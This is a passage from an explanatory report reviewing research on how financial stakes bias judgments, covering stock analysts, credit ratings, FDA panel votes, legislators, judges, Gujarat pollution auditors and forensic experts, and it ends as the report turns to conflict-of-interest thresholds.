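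Another possible explanation is that share prices depend more on long-term growth than on the next quarter's earnings. An analyst who wants to prop up a stock would then inflate the growth forecast even if nobody checked either forecast. Companies also like to beat quarterly forecasts, so a friendly analyst might set one too low. Some analysts could therefore be shading quarterly forecasts upwards and others downwards, leaving no bias on average. But shading in both directions should have made these forecasts less accurate at firms with more at stake, and Agrawal and Chen found no sign of that.

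Slow checking can't explain the whole pattern either. If it did, the investment-banking share should have raised growth forecasts generally, as it did recommendations, but it raised them only in technology. The contrast is still good evidence that a stake can bias one of an analyst's judgments without biasing another.

Analysts at firms that relied more on commissions also revised their quarterly forecasts slightly more often, apparently because of this brokerage stake. Their bold departures from other analysts' forecasts improved accuracy less than half as much as those of analysts at firms that relied less on commissions. Some of these revisions may have served mainly to get clients to trade, an effect that a study measuring only optimism would miss.

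### Did investors see through the bias?

Investors who know that an analyst's employer wants a company's business can adjust for the conflict of interest. They should give less weight to the analyst's praise of that company and more weight to criticism, because the analyst had a reason not to criticize.

Agrawal and Chen found that investors reacted less to upgrades and more to downgrades when the analyst's employer earned a larger share of its revenue from investment banking. When an analyst raised a stock to strong buy, its price rose by an average of 2.4 percent relative to the market over three days. If the employer's banking share was one standard deviation higher, the rise was smaller by 0.31 percentage points, or about an eighth. When an analyst dropped a stock from strong buy, its price fell by an average of 4.3 percent, and the same increase in the banking share deepened the fall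 by 0.42 points. The stocks' performance over the next year was unrelated to how conflicted the analyst had been, which suggests that the investors who set prices had discounted the advice by about the right amount, even during the bubble.

Michaely and Womack reached a less reassuring conclusion. Prices rose by 2.7 percent when an underwriter's own analyst recommended a newly listed company and by 4.4 percent when another analyst did. That 1.7-point gap could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the gap of about 18 points after a year. If investors discounted the underwriters' advice, they did so far too little. Biased advice about new companies may be harder to see through because these companies have short track records. However, this sample was much smaller than Agrawal and Chen's.

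Large investors corrected for analysts' bias better than small investors did. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated large trades, which mostly come from institutions such as pension funds, from small trades by individuals. Large traders did not react unusually to "buy" recommendations and sold after "hold" recommendations, so they apparently read "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell." Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold." Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst's employer was the company's underwriter, but small traders did not.

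The small traders lost money as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Agrawal and Chen's finding on performance, because if prices had fully allowed for the bias, even a naive buyer would have paid a fair price. The two studies measure conflicts differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) add that small traders follow analysts' recommendations but not their earnings forecasts. These traders therefore relied on the opinions that were harder to check and more closely related to the employer's stake.

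### What the 2003 settlement changed

In November 1999 Jack Grubman, then perhaps the most influential analyst of telephone companies, raised his rating of AT&T from hold to strong buy. His employer, Salomon Smith Barney, was apparently trying to win AT&T's banking business. After the dot-com bubble burst, investigators found emails in which analysts privately disparaged stocks they were recommending to the public.

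In April 2003 ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle charges over such research, and two more joined in 2004. The settlement barred analysts from accompanying bankers to sales presentations and required separate supervision of the research and banking departments. Firms had to base analysts' pay on the quality of their research instead of the banking business it brought in, and to disclose banking relationships in research reports. These rules greatly reduced what an analyst stood to gain from a happy client, though the bank could still gain as much as before.

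*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that, after the reforms, analysts whose employer had ties to a company were no longer more likely to issue an optimistic recommendation, but were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. Many firms also replaced their five-step rating scales with three-step ones, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. The reforms therefore reduced bias but may also have contributed to this loss of information.

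*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes research by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that compares the 12 banks punished in the settlement with other banks from 1998 to 2009. A bank counted as tied to a company if it had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Before the settlement, analysts with such ties were too optimistic at both groups of banks. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the 12 banks, and by 2009 it had disappeared. Until then, the remaining bias came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while their replacements showed none. At the other banks, both old and new analysts remained biased, although industry-wide rules introduced at about the same time also aimed to separate research from banking.

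Larocque and her colleagues conclude that punishment made biased research more costly for the 12 banks. The settlement also imposed special rules on those banks, so the fines may not fully explain the difference in bias. Either way, the same kind of banking relationship went with strong bias at one bank and almost none at another, so a threshold based only on the size of the relationship would have treated the two banks alike.

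With only three ratings available, many analysts began to single out their favourite stocks as "top picks." Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerage firms from 1999 to 2016. These picks were better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations, although they were also more likely to be banking clients, a possible sign of the old favouritism. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?*, calculate that a portfolio of top picks beat its benchmark by 17.6 percent a year. A banking relationship may give an analyst useful knowledge as well as a reason for bias, much as tax work can help an auditor. Bad picks were more likely to reflect the bank's own interests, and the analysts who made them were more likely to move down to a lower-ranked firm.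 Unlike individual investors, institutions could tell the bad picks from the good ones.

The SEC agreed to lift the settlement's remaining special restrictions, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court approved the change in December 2025. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. Robert Cook, who runs the industry regulator FINRA, replied in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's rules now cover more than 250 other firms as well, and that they bar bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay. The continuing bias at unpunished banks supports Levitt's worry that rules may achieve little without the threat of serious penalties. But that evidence stops in 2009, and FINRA's current rule, which dates from 2015, may work better than its predecessor did.

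Besides their interest in pay and banking fees, some analysts hope to work for the companies they cover. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that bank analysts' forecasts favoured possible future employers.

### Credit ratings and repeat customers

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The agency's stake is especially large in structured debt, which banks create by pooling loans such as mortgages and selling investors claims on the repayments. A bank that issues many of these securities can bring an agency a lot of repeat business.

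*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher returns on large issuers' securities than on similar, identically rated ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities later fell further in price. Agencies therefore seem to have rated their biggest customers more generously, and investors seem to have partly allowed for this, as they did with analysts. But large issuers may have differed from small ones in other ways, and an issuer's size only roughly indicates how much it was worth to a particular agency.

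In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) measured how much business each issuer brought to each rating agency. After adjusting for lasting differences between issuers and for the riskiness of the debt, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was larger for very complex securities and during the credit boom. The result for complex securities resembles the contrast between analysts' growth forecasts and quarterly forecasts, because a generous rating is easier to defend when few people can check the calculation. Selection remains a problem, because issuers have good reason to take their business to the agency that rates them most generously.

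Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, come closest to measuring how bias changes with the size of the stake. They used data on how much Indian companies paid rating agencies for other services. Agencies that received these payments gave the companies higher ratings than other agencies did. Companies that had paid also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and both differences grew with the amount paid.

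The defaults make this stronger evidence than a comparison of ratings alone. If the extra work had taught the agency about a company's hidden strengths, the higher rating would have been justified, and the company would not have defaulted more often than others with that rating. The result is also much clearer than any in the research on non-audit fees, perhaps partly because rating scales have many steps, so an agency can do a client a small favour, whereas an auditor who overlooks a serious error risks a lawsuit. But a company might also buy more services from an agency that had already overrated it, so the link between larger payments, higher ratings and more defaults doesn't prove that the payments came first.

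## Do experts and officials with larger interests decide differently?

Rating agencies are companies whose stake is a flow of fees. Governments also depend on individuals who have their own investments and consulting contracts, such as scientists on advisory panels, legislators and judges. Many of them vote in public and must declare their interests, often with the amount. Even so, most researchers have compared people who have an interest with people who have none, so there is better evidence on whether interests matter than on how much difference a larger one makes.

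### Votes on drug-approval panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs, but makes the final decision itself. Before each meeting, the experts declare any investments, consulting work, grants or speaking fees that involve the drug's maker (the sponsor) or its competitors.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings that each concerned a specific product, and compared the votes of members with and without financial ties at the same meeting. The members they compared had therefore judged the same drug on the same evidence.

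Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members with none. If 50 in every 100 members without ties voted yes, about 55 in every 100 with ties would do so. (The paper describes this as a 10 percent greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, but the calculation concerns individual votes.)

The effect came from ties to competitors. Members with those ties were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, although a competitor would usually prefer to see it rejected. Members with ties to the sponsor were 0.74 times as likely to vote for it, but that estimate was based on only 11 meetings, and its 95 percent interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may simply be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, the experts voted as they did because of their beliefs rather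 than the money.

The FDA then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which extended the data to 172 meetings, including some on vaccines and medical devices. The figures were 0.85 for ties to the sponsor and 1.13 for ties to a competitor, and neither was statistically significant. In a separate test, members with competitor ties cast 95 favourable votes, compared with about 82 expected from the votes of colleagues without ties. Neither study found that experts tended to vote for their own financial interests.

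Excluding members with financial ties would not have changed the result of any of the 76 votes in the first study. In the second, it would have changed seven of 139 results, but six of those changes only created or broke a tied vote. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

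At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, however, members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Neither study included this meeting, because the FDA didn't classify it as product-specific.

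Both studies recorded the size of many interests in dollar ranges, but neither tested whether members with larger interests voted differently. Such a test would have been difficult because few interests were large. In the data that Ackerley and colleagues collected, 83 percent of consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less, and only two of 246 investments exceeded $100,000. The FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15 percent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. The results may therefore be weak because the FDA had already excluded the people with the most to gain. Lurie and colleagues recommended barring members with large interests, but their voting results provide no evidence that those members were more biased than members with small interests.

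### One company or several?

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. This made it possible to separate members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

| Members' financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Share voting in favour, if 60 percent of members without ties do |
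|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69 percent |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 64 percent |
| Advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88 percent |

The first and third results were statistically significant, but the second was not. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) also reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or were its paid speakers, and had no similar tie to a competitor, were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and a competitor were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

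A general liking for the drug industry does not easily explain these results. If ties only reflected such an attitude, experts who worked for several companies should have been at least as favourable as those who worked for one.

The amount of money that depends on the decision is a better explanation. Suppose approval would raise the sponsor's share price by 5 percent and lower a competitor's by 3 percent. An expert with $20,000 in each company would gain $1,000 on one holding and lose $600 on the other, netting $400. An expert with only $10,000 in the sponsor would gain $500. The first expert has four times as much invested in the industry, so a rule based on total holdings would exclude that expert rather than the second, who has more to gain from approval.

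Independence could also matter, since an expert whom several companies want to hire can risk annoying one of them. But judging by the p-values, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16, so the contrast between one company and several is less certain than it looks.

Selection is also a serious problem, especially for advisory boards, because a company has good reason to invite scientists who already believe in its drug. Comparing votes at the same meeting doesn't remove it, because members arrive with different opinions. Pham-Kanter compares types of tie rather than amounts, so an odds ratio of 4.97 for advisory boards doesn't mean that board members received more money.

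Some members who declared no ties may also have had indirect ones. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members active in patient groups that drug companies fund. If such members count as having no interest, the gap between the two groups will look smaller than it is.

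### Researchers who test drugs

The experts on these panels rely on clinical trials, and many researchers who run trials also have ties to drug companies. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, in its guidance on planning trials, cites a *BMJ* study of 190 randomised trials. In that study, positive results were more common when the principal investigator had a financial tie to the drug's maker (odds ratio 3.57, 95 percent interval 1.7 to 7.7). If half the trials without such a tie had positive results, that ratio would imply positive results in 78 percent of trials with one (interval 63 to 89 percent).

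This is a large difference, but it doesn't show whether the amount of money matters, because a $500 speaking fee and a $500,000 stake both count as a financial tie. Research on trials in general has the same limitation.

The *BMJ* study also does not establish that the ties caused the positive results. Companies may hire the best investigators for their most promising drugs, so the results could be both positive and correct. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* raises the related possibility that industry-funded trials in leading journals are often the first major trials of a new treatment. Early positive trials tend to report larger effects than later ones.

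The association also doesn't appear in every study. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

### Legislators who own shares

Members of the US Congress must disclose their investments and may vote on laws that affect those investments. *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) compared these disclosures with five votes in the House of Representatives. Two were on loosening financial regulation, in 1999 and 2000, and three were on rescuing banks and carmakers in 2008. The 1999 law allowed the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers to complete a merger that would otherwise have been illegal, so a member who owned shares in either company stood to gain from the law.

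For each vote, Peterson and Grose calculated the proportion of each member's shares that was in the companies that would benefit most. They compared members who owned no shares in those companies with members whose proportion was one standard deviation above the average. The second group was 8 percentage points more likely to support the rescue of the carmakers, 5 points more likely to support the bank rescue in each of two votes, and 1.1 points more likely to support the 1999 law. Shares in big banks made no significant difference to the vote in 2000.

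The evidence is weaker than this list suggests, because Peterson and Grose used a lenient test of statistical significance. Only the result for car shares would pass the usual test. The effect in 1999 may have been small because 86 percent of those voting supported the law, which left little room for a larger one.

The results also depend on how Peterson and Grose measured the stake. One measure is a holding's percentage of the member's stock portfolio, so a member whose only shares are $1,000 of Ford scores 100 percent, while a member with $100,000 of Ford in a $1 million portfolio scores 10 percent. They also measured members' total stock market investments, both in dollars and as a percentage of their assets. Members with more dollars in the market were more likely to support the rescue of the carmakers, but the percentage made no clear difference. For the bank rescue, the percentage mattered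 slightly and the dollar amount did not.

Grose's separate study of the 2011 vote to raise the limit on US government debt seems to show how the chance of a yes vote rose with the size of a Congress member's holdings. Failure to raise the limit might have caused a market crash. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the predicted chance of voting yes was 59.8 percent for a member with $60,000 in shares and retirement accounts, 66.4 percent for one with $1 million, and 78.3 percent for one with $3 million.

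In all three figures, each additional $1 million multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 1.35. A logit model, a standard tool for analysing yes-or-no decisions, assumes a constant multiplier like this. As with the stock analysts, the fitted curve therefore can't show whether the effect really rises steadily at sums far larger than those in laboratory experiments. Also, a member who voted to avoid a market crash may have served the public as well as her own portfolio.

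Members' beliefs could explain much of the link between their shares and their votes. Someone who thinks banks are good for the country may both buy bank shares and vote to rescue banks. Peterson and Grose adjusted for party, general ideology, campaign contributions and the local economy, but not for members' opinions of particular industries. They warn that members choose their own investments, so the results don't prove that the shares influenced the votes. In *Political capital*, Hainmueller and Eggers (2014) found that members invest disproportionately in local companies and in companies that contribute to their campaigns. A vote that helps such a company could reflect loyalty to constituents or donors rather than the member's financial interest.

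Research on regulators' own investments is harder to find. Peterson and Grose cite Peterson (2018), which found that officials in one administrative agency made decisions that improved their own finances. They also cite Welch and Peters (1983), which found no direct link between legislators' agricultural investments and their votes on farming.

### Shares as a sign of loyalty

A legislator's shareholding may matter to a company even if it is too small to affect her judgment. Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, argues that share ownership helps politicians and companies trust each other. They can't sign a contract to exchange favours, because that would be bribery. But if a politician owns shares in a company, she will lose money by harming it.

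Tahoun found that members of Congress owned more stock in companies that contributed to their campaigns than in other companies. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 642 companies from 2004 to 2007, the difference was about 33 percent. Companies where ownership and contributions were more closely linked won more government contracts. When members sold their shares, the companies stopped contributing to them and lost future contracts.

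Admiration for a company alone doesn't easily explain why its contributions stopped after the sale. The earlier version also reports that politicians invested more in their contributors before being investigated for ethics violations, but not afterwards, when they had less power to help. However, a relationship could have ended for some other reason, leading to both the sale and the end of the contributions.

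Tahoun describes two ways in which the shares might work. A large holding would tie the politician's wealth to the company's success, so the amount would matter. A small one might be a sign of goodwill that leads to further contact, whatever the amount. He didn't try to separate the two. If the second is right, a threshold that exempts small holdings would also exempt some of the relationships it was meant to cover.

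### Judges and campaign money

Campaign contributions are another possible source of bias, but Selling notes in *Either with Us or Against Us* (2023) that political scientists have repeatedly failed to link companies' contributions to votes in Congress. Studies of elected judges, who can't treat campaign money as income but may need it to keep their jobs, have had clearer results.

In *The Partisan Price of Justice*, Kang and Shepherd (2011) studied four years of decisions by the supreme courts of all 50 states. The more money judges had received from business groups, the more likely they were to vote for the business in a case. The link was statistically significant only for judges who had won partisan elections, in which candidates run under a party label.

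Shepherd (2013), in *Justice at Risk*, a report for the progressive American Constitution Society, found a similar link in more than 2,345 decisions from 2010 to 2012, in both partisan and nonpartisan elections. A justice who received half of her contributions from business would be expected to vote for business almost two-thirds of the time. The link was stronger among Democratic justices. Shepherd suggests that Republican justices already tended to favour business, so contributions had less room to change their votes.

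This estimate also comes from a fitted curve, but *Justice at Risk* includes simple averages as well. In the table, a retention election is a vote only on whether a sitting justice should stay.

| How justices keep their seats | Business money per Republican justice | Republican votes for business | Business money per Democratic justice | Democratic votes for business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Not listed | 49.5% | Not listed | 43.4% |
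| Retention election | $9,017 | 51.5% | $736 | 45.1% |
| Nonpartisan election | $89,886 | 53.1% | $16,050 | 43.1% |
| Partisan election | $351,926 | 65.2% | $101,341 | 50.9% |

In these averages, support for business seems to rise mainly at the highest level of contributions rather than steadily. Republican justices in nonpartisan elections received ten times as much business money as those in retention elections, yet voted for business only 1.6 percentage points more often. Those in partisan elections received about four times as much as those in nonpartisan elections, and voted for business 12.1 points more often. Democratic justices show a similar pattern. But states that hold partisan elections may also have more conservative voters or laws more favorable to business, so the money may not explain the rise.

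### The same judges with no election ahead

In *Free to Judge Revisited*, Kang and Shepherd (2026) followed 31 state supreme court justices into their final terms to find out how much of the link between contributions and votes reflects shared beliefs. State law barred all of them from running again because of their age, so they no longer needed their contributors. If they had favoured business only to attract money for the next campaign, the link should have disappeared.

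Kang and Shepherd measured the stake as the percentage of a justice's campaign money that came from business, a measure similar to client importance in auditing. Their data covered almost 6,900 business cases. Each extra percentage point of business money was associated with a rise in the chance of a vote for business of 0.53 percentage points while a justice could still run again, and 0.45 points in the justice's final term. At those rates, a justice with 50 percent business money would be about 21 points more likely to vote for business than one with 10 percent if both could run again, and 18 points more likely if both were in their final terms.

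The need for re-election therefore accounts for only about 15 percent of the link. The fall was statistically significant, and Kang and Shepherd present it as further evidence that money biases judges. But it is much smaller than the fall of half to two-thirds in their 2023 book, which compared justices in their final term with other justices. Following the same justices deals better with selection, although 31 is a small sample.

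Shared belief may not explain all of the remaining 85 percent. A justice might still feel grateful to the people who paid for her last campaign, or might have grown used to seeing cases from their side. But gratitude would probably fade with time, and the link between money and votes didn't weaken further as retirement approached.

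## What predicts bias better than the amount of money?

The amount at stake leaves a lot unexplained. Business contributions were linked to justices' votes almost as strongly after the justices no longer needed the money, and analysts with the same kind of banking tie were biased at some banks but not at others. Other possible influences are who chooses and pays the person judging, whether the pay depends on the verdict, whether a job or more work may follow, whether the person has ties to one company or several, and whether anyone will check the judgment.

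### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how bias depends on who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported the readings to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator, which could order the plant to close. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

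The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought in work. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

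In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved them to the new system for 2009 and 2010.

The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

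Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust and soot from boilers, and 73 percent of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the colleges' measurements, 59 percent of readings were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range. The auditors had apparently invented readings that met the limit but weren't low enough to look suspicious, much as some people in the dice experiments claimed the second-best number.

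Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator received honest reports. Its size is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group were extremely dirty. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

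A false report no longer helped an auditor to win work and had become riskier. These changes are a likelier explanation for the fall in the auditors' bias than the near doubling of their fees. The fee rose by only about $420, while taking the measurements properly cost auditors about $520 more. The fall in bias as fees rose therefore doesn't show that larger stakes make auditors more honest.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant than when the plant had hired them, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

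### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, which is too few plants per group for clear results.

Some of the changes might also have failed on their own. If plants had still chosen their auditors, paying from a central pool would not have stopped them from looking for lenient auditors. Random assignment alone would have left plants free to offer bribes. Repeat checks would have made bribes riskier for auditors, but if plants had still done the hiring, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency.

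Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before anyone had mentioned pay for accuracy, so some combination of assignment, fixed pay and repeat checks must have had an effect. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This rise is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers introduced the payments for all the plants in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could explain it.

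Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in the valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, possibly because the participants apparently believed their biased valuations. Many of the Gujarat auditors, by contrast, were making figures up and knew how to be more accurate once they were paid for it. Paying for accuracy also works only if somebody can measure the right answer soon afterwards, which is possible for wastewater but not for most decisions about whether to approve a drug.

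### Experts for the prosecution and the defence

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports another experiment, which varied only the side that experts believed had hired them. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same files and assess how dangerous certain offenders were. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

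The gap between the two groups was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if the scores followed a bell curve, about 80 percent of the prosecution's experts would score above the average for the defence's experts. Differences in pay can't explain this gap, and neither can selection, because the experts didn't choose their side.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an accusation of child sexual abuse was credible. Their ratings did not differ significantly by whether the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had supposedly hired them. But those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the accusation more than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. Otzipka and Volbert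 also describe two earlier sets of experiments that both used the same letters from the prosecution and defence. Only one set found that the letters biased participants.

The participants in the 2026 study knew that the case was an exercise, whereas the American experts thought they were working for a real client. This difference may explain the weaker result. It also suggests that the name at the top of a letter matters less than the relationship that normally comes with it.

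In real cases, experts can also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would work on death penalty cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would deal with both this selection and the influence of being hired.

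### When pay depends on the verdict

A fee that depends on the answer is the most obvious threat to honest judgment. Big Think describes research on parts of the United States where forensic laboratories are paid for conclusions that lead to guilty verdicts. Under the old system in Gujarat, a plant could refuse to pay for an unfavourable report.

But people can be biased even when their payment doesn't depend on their verdict. In the Munich study, the decision makers kept their gifts whatever they chose, and still favoured the giver. A rule that banned only fees tied to the verdict would also miss an auditor who receives a flat fee this year and hopes for another next year.

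### The prospect of a job

A future job can be worth far more than a fee, but it doesn't appear in payment records while the person is still making the judgment. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with those of other agencies. Suppose two agencies normally agree about a company, but one rates it a step higher while the analyst who will later join the company is responsible for the rating. The difference would suggest that the analyst inflated the rating.

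Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but there was no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings, so general leniency can't explain the result. Market measures of the employers' credit quality also showed that the inflated ratings had become less informative, so the analysts probably hadn't spotted strengths that everyone else had missed. However, an analyst who sincerely overrates a company may want to work there for that reason, which would produce the same pattern without any hope of a reward.

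Stock analysts at banks seem to behave similarly, since Horton, Serafeim and Wu found that their forecasts favoured possible future employers.

Job prospects can also improve judgment. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to securities issued from 2000 to 2009. Just over a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's. The banks seemed to value accuracy, since an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products was 78 percent more likely to get such a job. When these jobs became easier to get, analysts became more accurate, presumably because they worked harder to impress.

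But Kempf also found that analysts who were optimistic about one bank's securities were more likely to get a job at that bank, although optimism did not improve their chances with banks in general. Analysts seem to have an incentive to be accurate if they want a job somewhere in the industry, but they can also have an incentive to favour a particular company if they want to work there. Kempf therefore argues that banning analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than banning them from joining any bank.

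Government officials value these prospects too. Some US restrictions on what federal employees can do after leaving government apply only to those above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just below that level, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same bunching among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those who had earned at least 75 percent of a Congress member's salary.

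Giving up a pay rise to keep a career option open doesn't prove that an official goes easy on future employers. Drexel LeBow's *Closing Revolving Door*, a summary of the research on federal employees, estimates that removing all the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3 percent, a modest effect. Companies may also want former regulators for their expertise. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after hiring one, which would be surprising if the job were merely payment for past favours.

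### One company or several?

Kempf's contrast between one bank and banks in general resembles the voting on drug panels, where only members tied solely to the sponsor clearly favoured it. In both cases, someone with several possible sources of income has less reason to please any one of them, though selection could also explain the pattern.

### Will anyone check?

Repeat checks were only one part of the Gujarat experiment, but other evidence suggests that checking matters. Stock analysts' conflicts of interest affected their long-term forecasts but not their quarterly ones, which could soon be compared with actual results. Columbia Business School's *Inflated Private Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk Columbia Study Says* reports that private credit ratings, which outsiders generally can't see, are more inflated and less accurate than public ones. But companies that use private ratings may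 be harder to assess, so secrecy may not fully explain the difference.

Audits can also change the effect of money. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A well-paid official has more to lose if caught, so higher wages discourage dishonesty only when there is some chance of being caught.

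### How the amount compares

| Feature | Strength of the evidence | Main settings | How easily a rule could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of money | Mixed. Bias rises with the amount in some settings, but not in others | Prescribing, audits, credit ratings | Easily for fees and shares, but not for future business |
| Who chooses and pays | Strong for hiring and payment together with other changes, mixed for hiring alone | Pollution audits, forensic experts | Easily, from the contract |
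| Pay depends on the verdict | Plausible, but few studies isolate it | Investment advice, pollution audits | Easily if the terms are written down, hardly at all if they are unspoken |
| Prospect of a job | Fairly strong for a job at the company under review, but without random assignment | Credit ratings, stock research | Usually only after the person moves |
| Exclusive tie | Suggestive | Drug panels, credit ratings | Easily, if people must declare all their ties |
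| Checking | Fairly strong, though the best experiment combined it with other changes | Pollution audits, stock forecasts | Easily, because the institution can arrange the checks itself |

Few of these studies measured the amount of money alongside another feature, so they can't show which predicts bias better. An exception is a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite. It compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency appeared to have more business at stake. In that study, a larger amount worsened the conflict that exists when the company under review pays for the rating.

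A threshold based only on the amount can therefore flag the wrong person. Suppose one reviewer receives $20,000 from a central pool for a report that somebody else will check, while another receives $5,000 from the company under review, which chose her and may hire her again. A $10,000 threshold would flag only the first reviewer, although the evidence gives more reason to worry about the second.

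## Where do existing rules set their money thresholds, and on what evidence?

Most conflict-of-interest rules rely on the amount of money at stake, even though other features of a conflict may predict bias better. Their thresholds vary widely. A US federal judge who owns one share in a company can't hear its case, while a federal agency official can own $15,000 of its stock and still help decide whether it wins a contract.

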